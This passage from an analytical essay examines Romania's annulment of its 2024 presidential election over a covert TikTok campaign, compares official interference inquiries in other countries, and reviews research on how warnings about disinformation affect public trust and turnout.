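The covert campaign's effect also has to be separated from TikTok's overall effect. Georgescu had real volunteers, who coordinated on the messaging app Telegram, and many people enjoyed his videos. If TikTok as a whole won him a million votes, the fake accounts and undeclared payments might have won most of them or very few. To find out, researchers would need TikTok's records of why it recommended each video, but the Irish regulator has rejected one team's application for data on this election.

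### 2,740 votes

Lasconi beat Ciolacu to second place by 2,740 votes out of about 9.2 million, or 0.03%. If 1,371 of Lasconi's voters had switched to Ciolacu, he would have gone to the run-off instead. As a share of the vote, that is less than a seventh of the switch needed to change the result in Michigan in 2016.

Georgescu's own place was much safer. To miss the run-off he had to finish third, behind both Lasconi and Ciolacu. That could have happened in several ways:

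| What the lost voters would have done | Votes Georgescu had to lose | Share of his total |
|---|---|---|
| Split almost evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu | about 233,000 | 11% |
| All voted for Ciolacu | about 348,000 | 16% |
| Stayed at home or chose a minor candidate | about 351,000 | 17% |

So the covert campaign put Georgescu in the run-off only if it accounted for at least one in nine of his votes. It could have determined who his opponent was with far fewer votes. Suppose it won him 50,000 votes, about 2% of his total, and that 28% of those voters would otherwise have chosen Ciolacu and 22% Lasconi. Without the campaign, Ciolacu would have gained 14,000 votes and Lasconi 11,000, which would have put him 260 votes ahead of her and into the run-off.

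The percentages are invented, and if the campaign took more votes from Lasconi than from Ciolacu, it didn't affect which of them came second. There is no evidence that its organisers cared. But it shows that a campaign can change who reaches a run-off by accident, by drawing slightly more votes from one rival than from another. (Neither change would have decided who became president, because the run-off never took place.)

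The court based its decision on the fairness of the campaign, not on this narrow gap. It would have been much easier to show that the irregularities might have changed which two candidates reached the run-off than to show that they put Georgescu there.

### The rerun and the argument two years later

The electoral bureau refused to register Georgescu for the new election in May 2025, and the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal, ruling that his conduct was contrary to democratic principles, though no court had convicted him. Simion took over as the main nationalist candidate and won 41% in the first round. He lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4% to 53.6%.

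Simion's 41% was slightly more than his and Georgescu's combined share in November. This suggests that most of the demand for a nationalist candidate was real and lasting. The comparison is an imperfect test, because anger at the annulment may have won Simion votes, and people persuaded by the 2024 campaign may have stayed persuaded.

The government still hasn't settled on one explanation for the annulment. On 10 November 2026 President Dan listed both financial irregularities and Russian influence among the reasons (Nunuț 2026, *Nicușor Dan explică de ce au fost anulate alegerile prezidențiale*). Two weeks later AUR published a report of more than 430 pages attacking the Constitutional Court (Antipa 2026, *AUR prezintă raportul privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). AUR has an interest in the dispute because its leader lost the rerun. It argues that the accusation of Russian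 interference served as a "common language" for several groups that each had an interest in stopping the election (Cristescu 2026, *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor*).

The presidency replied that the court's evidence was incomplete because there had been too little time to check it, but that later checks had confirmed it. It also argued that the court didn't need to quantify the effect on voters, only to establish a significant distortion. On 27 November, Dan told reporters in Brussels that Russian influence was not the court's reason for annulling the election (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Within hours he clarified that he had meant only the legal basis. He explained that whether a state was behind the digital campaign made no difference to the annulment (Agerpres, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). He maintains that Russia tried to manipulate the election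 and that a 2025 report by the prosecutor general proves Russian influence.

Dan is right about the legal grounds, and the distinction is reasonable because a candidate who hides his spending breaks the law whoever the donor is. But many people in Romania and abroad had understood the annulment as a response to a Russian attack, and the court had done little to discourage that view. Its decision referred to Romania's sovereignty and drew on information from the foreign intelligence service.

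Dan has promised a full report on the interference, but it still hadn't appeared by the second anniversary of the annulment (Digi24, 2026, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport*). Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the decision a black mark on the court's history in an interview (Novacovici and Hera, 2026, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*). The court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, has defended the decision for alerting the world to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*), which may be a useful effect but isn't a legal reason for the ruling.

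### When may a court annul an election?

After the Romanian decision, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, when a court may annul an election. The resulting *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out general standards and doesn't judge whether the Romanian court was right.

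The basic test comes from the commission's older code of good electoral practice, under which a court or other appeal body must be able to annul an election "where irregularities may have affected the outcome". The words "may have" make this test much easier to meet than one that requires proof that the outcome changed. But the commission treats annulment as a last resort for exceptional circumstances, because a judge who annuls an election overrules the voters. If courts annulled elections over minor misconduct that hadn't affected the outcome, people might lose trust in them or stop turning out for reruns.

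The test of whether irregularities could have changed a result works well when officials can count the suspect ballots. In May 2016 Alexander Van der Bellen won Austria's presidential run-off by about 31,000 votes. The losing side challenged the result, and Austria's Constitutional Court found that officials had mishandled postal votes in districts with almost 78,000 of them. The court had no evidence that anybody had cheated, but it ordered a new run-off because the affected votes outnumbered the margin. Van der Bellen won again, by a larger margin.

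A campaign on social networks does not produce a set of suspect ballots that a court can count. The court could count everyone who might have seen a post, but half of Romania uses TikTok, so this number would exceed the margin in almost any election and the test would not separate campaigns that mattered from those that didn't. If the court counted only voters who had demonstrably changed their minds because of a covert post, it would find almost none, since ballots are secret and nobody can observe how those people would have voted otherwise. It therefore needs an estimate of the campaign's effect, which researchers rarely manage to produce even with years to work.

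The Venice Commission recognises that the Romanian case was different in this respect. The fault lay in the campaign before the vote, not in the voting or counting. It accepts that courts may have to consider violations by private actors and on social media, including those with foreign funding, but warns that these are particularly hard to prove. Several of its recommendations are about the process:

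- The Venice Commission wants the highest electoral body to take the decision and a court to be able to review it.
- If a constitutional court can act on its own initiative at all, the law should regulate this clearly and limit it to exceptional circumstances.
- The decision should identify the violations and the evidence precisely.
- Secret intelligence must not be the only basis. Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025) gives the reason, which is that it doesn't allow enough transparency.

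Romania's procedure compares badly with this list. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on its own initiative, and nobody could appeal. Its main evidence was a set of intelligence summaries declassified two days earlier. Publishing them helped because anyone could then read the claims, but readers had no way to check, for example, that 25,000 accounts had acted together. Georgescu also complained that he had no chance to answer the accusations.

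Even so, the court could reach one of its findings without secret evidence or a theory of how voters were persuaded. Georgescu had declared that he spent nothing, yet his campaign was large and conspicuous. Whether that justified annulling the votes of nine million people, rather than prosecuting him, is a separate question.

### Official inquiries outside the courts

Governments in the United States, Britain and Canada have also investigated interference without having the power to undo an election. Each investigation examined something different.

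The US intelligence agencies published *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* in January 2017, two months after Donald Trump's victory. They concluded with high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign to undermine faith in the election and damage Hillary Clinton. But they said they had not assessed its effect on the outcome, because their job is to assess foreign actors' intentions, capabilities and actions, not to analyse American politics or public opinion.

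It made sense for the agencies to assess Russia's intentions but not the effect on voters, because an intercepted order can show what a government wanted, but not how a voter in Wisconsin reacted to a meme. The problem was that no other official body assessed the effect. Some of Trump's supporters wrongly took the agencies' silence to mean that they had found no effect, and some of his opponents wrongly treated proof of Russia's intentions as proof that it had succeeded.

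In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examined Russian interference in the 2016 Brexit referendum and published its findings in *Russia* (2020). When it asked MI5, the domestic security service, for written evidence, it initially received six lines. The committee found that the government hadn't sought an assessment of interference after the vote, and contrasted this with how quickly the United States had produced one. It considered the effect on the result difficult or impossible to measure and didn't try. But it argued that the public should know whether a hostile state had tried to interfere, even unsuccessfully, and asked the intelligence agencies to find out.

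The government refused to carry out a retrospective assessment, replying that one was unnecessary because it had seen no evidence of successful interference. That reply carries less weight because nobody had looked for such evidence, so the government could have truthfully said the same thing even if interference had succeeded.

Canada went furthest towards judging the effect of interference. Its government appointed a judge, Marie-Josée Hogue, to lead a public inquiry into foreign interference, mainly by China, in the 2019 and 2021 federal elections. In her first report, in May 2024, she considered the national result separately from the results in individual constituencies.

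Hogue concluded that, nationally, interference hadn't changed which party formed the government. She could be confident of this because the Liberals had won 160 seats to the Conservatives' 119. Erin O'Toole, who led the Conservatives in 2021, estimated that interference had cost his party between five and nine seats. Even if all nine had moved from the Liberals to the Conservatives, the Liberals would still have led by 151 to 128, so Hogue didn't have to decide whether his estimate was right.

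Hogue was less certain about single constituencies. In Steveston–Richmond East, near Vancouver, the Conservative Kenny Chiu lost his seat in 2021. False stories that his proposed register of foreign agents would threaten Chinese Canadians had circulated in Chinese-language media and on the messaging app WeChat. Hogue found a reasonable possibility that the stories had affected the result, but because the ballot was secret, she couldn't tell whether they had changed enough votes. It was also uncertain how far the Chinese government was behind the stories.

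A "reasonable possibility" is a low standard. Chiu lost by about 3,500 votes out of roughly 39,000, so about one voter in 22 would have had to switch from him to the Liberal candidate. That is around 35 times the effect of ordinary campaign contact near a general election. But the stories portrayed a large local community's own member of parliament as a threat to it. If they had reached everyone in the constituency and been as effective as the Oregon abortion letters, which moved about four voters in a hundred, they would have fallen just short of changing the result.

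| Body | What it examined | Its answer on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria's Constitutional Court, 2016 | Whether the affected ballots outnumbered the margin | They did, so it ordered a new run-off |
| US intelligence agencies, 2017 | What Russia intended and did | They made no assessment |
| British parliamentary committee, 2020 | Whether the government had investigated | Nobody had assessed interference |
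| Canadian inquiry, 2024 | Whether interference could have changed seats or the government | No change of government; possibly one seat |
| Romania's Constitutional Court, 2024 | Whether the campaign broke the rules and distorted the vote | It annulled the election without an estimate |

Hogue's approach to the national result is worth copying, but it depends on a comfortable margin. She also had more than six months to hear witnesses, whereas the Romanian judges had two days and faced a gap of 2,740 votes.

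### Broken rules or a changed result

A court that asks only whether somebody broke the rules can work with evidence it understands, such as bank transfers, missing labels and false declarations, and doesn't have to guess how people would have voted. This approach can also be defended on moral grounds, because a candidate who cheats has no right to demand that opponents prove exactly how much the cheating helped, especially if he hid the information they would need.

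This approach is weak because almost every election includes some violation, so a losing party could nearly always find one. It also invites sabotage, because if fake support for a winner were enough to void an election, the loser's friends could provide it themselves. Šlerka found that 100,000 likes on TikTok cost €236. The hijacked PNL campaign shows how easily outsiders can attach a candidate's name to somebody else's publicity, perhaps without the candidate's knowledge. A court could guard against this by requiring proof that the winner organised or knowingly accepted the help. Romanian prosecutors later claimed to have evidence that Georgescu knew of Peșchir's plans, but the court didn't have that evidence when it ruled.

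A court that required proof that interference changed the result would avoid these problems, but it would never annul an election over online interference, however serious. No one has ever proved that a covert campaign on a social network changed a result, and the platforms hold most of the evidence that could prove it.

Most courts therefore need something in between, and how strong the evidence has to be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that interference changed the result. A court that annuls makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and one that lets the result stand makes a mistake with probability p. It should annul if

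**p > cost of a wrongful annulment ÷ (cost of a wrongful annulment + cost of leaving a wrong result in place)**

If annulling a valid election and leaving the wrong winner in office are equally bad, the threshold for annulment is 50%, the ordinary standard in a civil case. If a wrongful annulment is four times as bad, the court should be at least 80% sure that the wrong candidate won. If leaving the wrong winner in office is nine times as bad, a 10% chance is enough to annul. Judges can't put numbers on these harms, but the formula shows why reasonable people who agree about the evidence can disagree about the verdict.

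A wrongful annulment discards valid votes and can leave people in power whom the voters wanted to remove. The court extended Iohannis's term, which was about to end, until his successor took office. Leaving a wrong result in place may give the country five years under a president it didn't choose and reward whoever cheated.

Wrongly annulling an election does much less harm if the rerun is fair, because voters can make the same choice again, as Austrians did in 2016. Romanians couldn't, because the authorities had barred Georgescu, the winner of the first round. Excluding him may have been right for other reasons, such as the criminal charges against him, but it meant that if the judges were wrong to annul the election in December, voters couldn't correct the mistake in May.

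The threshold also has to account for how rarely small campaigns change results. Suppose a court starts from the earlier estimate that a campaign reaching one voter in ten changes the winner of an evenly matched election at most about 1% of the time. To raise that probability from 1% to 50%, the court needs evidence 99 times as likely to exist if the campaign decided the election as if it didn't. Thousands of fake accounts are poor evidence, because operators create them whether or not the campaign works. A margin of a few thousand votes is much better evidence, and so is a sudden rise in support only where people saw the campaign. Romania had the narrow margin, but only between second and third place, and nobody has shown such a rise in support.

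Judges can avoid some of these choices if officials act earlier. Before the vote, Romania's electoral authority told TikTok to label candidates' posts, and afterwards it complained that TikTok hadn't labelled Georgescu's. A fine or an order to remove unlabelled videos in early November would have required proof only that somebody had broken a rule, and a mistake would have done little harm. By 6 December, the only remedy left that could affect the result was the most drastic one, annulling the election.

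## Can a campaign harm democracy without changing votes?

Two years after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election, Romanians are still arguing about whether it should have. The TikTok campaign may have done more damage through that reaction than through its posts. Such indirect effects come from how people respond to a campaign, or to news of it, and can occur even if its messages persuade no one.

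### From discovery to distrust

An indirect effect on trust usually develops like this:

1. An operator runs a campaign that few people notice.
2. A researcher, platform or government discovers it.
3. Journalists and politicians report it, and some exaggerate its power.
4. People who never saw a post conclude that it fooled many other voters.
5. They come to doubt the result, or think less of those who voted the other way.

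The news coverage can reach far more people than the campaign did. An operator can even skip the first two steps by boasting. Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* (2020) reported that in October 2020, Iranian operators used publicly available voter registration data to email Americans and claim that they had hacked the election. Facebook's head of security policy said that as hiding gets harder, operators exploit the expectation of interference to seem more powerful than they are. According to USC (2021), the Internet Research Agency did this around the 2018 midterms, when it claimed to run thousands of fake accounts.

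The best evidence on the first three steps comes from a leak of about 3,000 files from the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian companies behind Doppelgänger. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, describes the files in the podcast *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. A promotional video for the Kremlin opened with the fact that Western researchers had exposed the operation and named it Doppelgänger. Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was its client.

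Its European audience seems to have been small. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that the agency's propaganda advertisements got just over 123,000 clicks in the EU after the EU sanctioned it in July 2023. That is fewer than three clicks for every 10,000 residents. Pamment and Tsurtsumia, who also studied the leaked files, found in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025) that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position.

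So publicity can help an operator impress its sponsor, but the files don't show that anybody in Germany or France lost trust in an election because of the coverage. Evidence for the last two steps has to come from studies of citizens.

### Karpf's argument about politicians

Exaggerated claims about influence campaigns often start with an accurate number. The Internet Research Agency's "Blacktivist" Facebook page had 360,000 likes, more than the verified Black Lives Matter page. But an unknown share of Blacktivist's likes, comments and shares came from the agency's own staff and fake accounts, as political communication scholar David Karpf points out in *On Digital Disinformation and Democratic Myths* (MediaWell, 2019).

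Karpf thinks such exaggeration is dangerous because of its effect on politicians. He argues that most Americans have never followed politics closely, but that politicians and journalists long behaved as if voters were watching and would punish anyone who lied or broke a promise. This belief, which he calls the "myth of the attentive public", can restrain politicians even if it is false, as long as they believe it.

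Disinformation can weaken the belief in two ways. Politicians see other people lie without consequences, and they keep hearing that experts with enough data can steer the electorate. Many people believed this of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that boasted of targeting voters by personality, though Karpf finds essentially no evidence that its methods changed votes. A politician who concludes that voters are so easily fooled has less reason to answer a reporter honestly or cast an unpopular vote. On this account, propaganda could do serious harm without persuading anybody, and researchers who overstate its power would add to the harm.

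The argument is plausible, but its central claim is untested. Karpf cites good evidence that voters pay little attention and are hard to persuade, but no evidence that politicians have changed their minds about voters or lie more as a result. He writes that researchers almost unanimously consider these indirect trends "toxic and abundant", but their agreement can't replace measurements of those trends.

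The effect of propaganda is also hard to separate from that of party loyalty. If most voters back their party whatever happens, as Karpf says, that loyalty alone lets politicians lie safely. He acknowledges that the norms were already weakening in the 1990s. He suspects that the end of the Cold War contributed, because American leaders no longer worried about how a hostile rival would read their behaviour. In his account, online propaganda only amplifies the weakening. A small covert campaign would be responsible for a small part of that amplification, unless journalists and politicians made the campaign look much bigger.

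Researchers could test Karpf's claim by asking legislators, over several years, whether they expect voters to punish a lie. They could then randomly give some legislators an exaggerated account of a propaganda campaign and others an accurate one, and compare their answers.

### Why people think others are easily fooled

News of a campaign can damage trust in a result only if people believe the campaign worked on somebody, and they seldom think it worked on them. In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2024), 300 people in Britain and about as many in the United States rated how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could recognise false news. Participants who were more confident in their own ability relative to other people's tended to consider misinformation more dangerous (the correlation was 0.28 in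 Britain and 0.30 in the United States).

Those correlations are modest, but this gap in confidence predicted worry more reliably than anything else in the study, including dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. Participants' views of strangers mattered more than their views of friends and family. In a second experiment, participants who were more worried were more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation. People who think strangers are gullible may therefore help spread stories that reinforce that view. But Altay and Acerbi measured these attitudes at only one point in time, so the worry could have come before the gap in confidence.

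### What warnings do to the people who read them

People who think the other side's voters were tricked may see little reason to accept its victory. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested whether warnings about disinformation encourage this thinking. They randomly divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. One read an alarming article about disinformation, another read an article that cited the same research but added findings on disinformation's limited reach and effects, and the third read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

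| Outcome | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing disinformation as a problem | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19 | No significant change |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | No significant change |
| Accepting election results even if the winners used false claims | No significant change | No significant change |
| Support for democracy as a system | No significant change | No significant change |

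The alarming article made people slightly less satisfied with how democracy was working, but it didn't detectably make them less willing to accept a defeat. The 95% interval for that outcome ran from −0.32 to +0.12, so a small effect remains possible.

Even the effect on satisfaction is uncertain. Its interval ran from −0.37 to −0.01, and it wouldn't be statistically significant after a strict correction for the study's seven outcomes. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted the effect, and one short article had little room to add to the public's worries, since people who read nothing already rated disinformation 5.6 out of 7 as a problem. The researchers expect the harm to build up as people see repeated warnings, though it could also wear off between them.

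In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) checked how long such effects last. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong imitation Facebook posts and then asked them to judge true and false claims. Some saw fact-checks or tips on spotting false news, others saw news coverage of misinformation, and a control group saw none of these.

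In the United States, ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 on a four-point scale and belief in true ones by about 0.13. This does more harm than good if most of what people read is true. Someone who sees 19 true stories for every false one would lose far more accurate beliefs than mistaken ones. Coverage also made Poles more sceptical of true claims, while none of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong. Most of the posts didn't change general trust in institutions such as the press, science and government. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

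Hoes and colleagues also tested a version of the news coverage that told readers misinformation was less widespread than people often suggest. It made Americans and Poles about as sceptical of true claims as the ordinary version did. This seems to conflict with the other experiment, in which a balanced article did no harm, but the two studies measured different things. The added context was also easy to miss, and more than a third of participants failed a question about what they had just seen.

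### Lost trust and real votes in Georgia

Surveys can show that people have lost faith in elections, but not whether they act on that distrust. Georgia's two runoffs on 5 January 2021, which decided control of the US Senate, were a chance to check. After Donald Trump lost the 2020 presidential election, he and his allies claimed that he had lost Georgia because of fraud. Voters who believed that the count was rigged might well have stayed at home for the runoffs.

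In *Online engagement with 2020 election misinformation and turnout*, Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) matched Twitter accounts to Georgia's voting records. Of 7,324 users active before and after the presidential election, 558 had liked or retweeted posts that promoted the fraud claims, and 1,071 had liked or retweeted posts that rejected them. The researchers compared each user's turnout in the runoff with their turnout in November, adjusting for past voting and how often the user liked or shared Trump's tweets.

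People who endorsed the fraud claims were about 1.5 points less likely to vote than expected, but the interval ran from −4.4 to +1.4. Those who endorsed posts rejecting the claims were 2.4 points more likely to vote (0.6 to 4.0). The link between fraud claims and lower turnout was clearer, though still marginal, among people who engaged with many such posts. Other explanations are possible. Some people who shared the claims may have been devoted to Trump and uninterested in an election without him, and the adjustments may not fully remove that difference.

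Disappointment after a defeat could also have kept Republicans at home, but it hadn't obviously done so before. Green and colleagues note that a Republican comfortably won a Senate runoff in Georgia in 2008, soon after Barack Obama won the presidency.

Fraga, Peskowitz and Szewczyk (2025), in *Can Elite Allegations of Election Fraud Demobilize Supporters?*, found that turnout among Trump supporters fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to other voters. About 2.46 million Georgians had voted for Trump in November. If the whole difference came from his voters staying home because of the fraud claims, each Republican candidate would have lost about 42,000 votes. The closer of the two runoffs had a margin of about 55,000, so those votes would have come close to changing the result but would not have changed it. Fraga and colleagues found a smaller decline in the 2022 runoff and describe the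 effects as modest and short-lived.

The runoffs are also a problem for Karpf's argument, because they suggest that spreading falsehoods can hurt the politicians who do it. The claims may have discouraged supporters of the party that made them.

The effect in Georgia is best read as an upper limit on what a small campaign could achieve. The sitting president repeated these fraud claims to a national audience for two months. A poll that December found that 77% of Republicans believed fraud had been widespread, yet turnout among Trump's supporters fell by less than two points relative to other voters. A few hundred fake accounts could hardly have a larger effect. People can evidently say that an election was stolen and still vote in the next one, either because they are angry or because they don't fully act on the belief.

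People can also act on distrust in ways that turnout doesn't measure. The Election Integrity Partnership tracked falsehoods about the 2020 US election, and its *EIP Final Report* calls the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 the culmination of months of false and misleading claims online. The attack is the clearest example of severe harm from doubts about a result. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that political leaders drove most of the disinformation about that election and relied heavily on the mass media. A covert campaign could have contributed, but the doubts didn't depend on one.

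### Harassment

The argument that a few accounts are enough is strongest for harassment. A national electorate won't notice 50 accounts that each post two messages a day, but if those accounts send all 100 messages to one local official, they may make that person's working life unbearable. If an official resigns or a candidate withdraws as a result, the campaign has changed who holds office or who runs for it, even if no voter has changed sides.

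Individual cases of harassment are well documented. Jessikka Aro, a Finnish journalist, faced years of abuse after she began investigating pro-Russian trolls in 2014, and a Finnish court later sentenced the founder of a website to prison, partly for defaming her. In Georgia, Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani falsely accused two election workers, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, of tampering with ballots in 2020. They received many threats, and Moss gave up election work. A jury awarded the two women $148 million in 2023. Because Giuliani made his accusations openly, the case shows the effects of harassment but not of covert accounts.

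The number of people that covert campaigns drive out is much less clear. In a 2020 survey by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, nearly three-quarters of the women journalists who responded had experienced online violence, and about two in five had faced attacks that they linked to organised disinformation. Only a few per cent said that they had quit a job or left journalism because of online violence. The respondents were volunteers, so the figures can't be applied to all journalists, and targets usually can't tell whether an attacker is hired or sincere. The survey would also have missed many people who had already left. People who decide never to run for office are even harder to count.

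Aro kept reporting, and James Talarico stayed in the Texas Senate race after the fake video and won. But both had public support and large organisations behind them. A school board volunteer has neither and would probably be easier to drive out.

### Informing people without inflating the threat

Publicity can help a campaign, but saying little about it can also do harm. Voters can't allow for a fake account if nobody has told them about it, and people accused in a false story need someone to correct it. If the story comes out later, a government that kept quiet can look as if it had something to hide. Britain's refusal to assess interference in the Brexit referendum left the public without an answer.

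Jungherr and Rauchfleisch themselves warn against playing down the danger. Most studies estimate the effect on the average citizen and may miss serious effects in fringe communities. The risks are also higher in countries with weak media and democratic institutions, and in countries facing sustained foreign campaigns, such as Taiwan. To handle the uncertainty, Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) recommends that governments spread their efforts over several measures and adjust them as evidence comes in. These would include fact-checking and labels on posts, as well as slower investments in local journalism and media literacy.

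Whether a warning informs people or exaggerates a campaign's influence depends mostly on what it includes. A useful warning describes the trick so that people can recognise it, gives the best estimate of how many real people saw it, and makes clear when nobody knows whether it changed any votes. A useful warning about Doppelgänger would explain that a Russian company copied newspapers' websites and that its advertisements got about 123,000 clicks across the EU in a year or so. A headline about a Russian assault on European minds would leave out both facts, and the operators could count it as a success.

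Even a careful warning can only help if people see it. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues used surveys and records of online behaviour from around the 2020 and 2022 US elections in *Inattention and Differential Exposure*. They found that few people had one-sided news diets, but coverage questioning claims of election fraud often failed to reach the public. Someone who mostly ignores political news may see an alarming headline and miss the article that puts it in context.

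Less worry isn't always better, either. The balanced article lowered concern, but the experiment couldn't show whether readers ended up closer to the truth, because nobody knows how worried they ought to be. The article's reassurance rested on research about the limited reach of false information, mostly in the United States. It would have been a poor guide for Romanians in November 2024, when Georgescu's TikTok audience was growing quickly.
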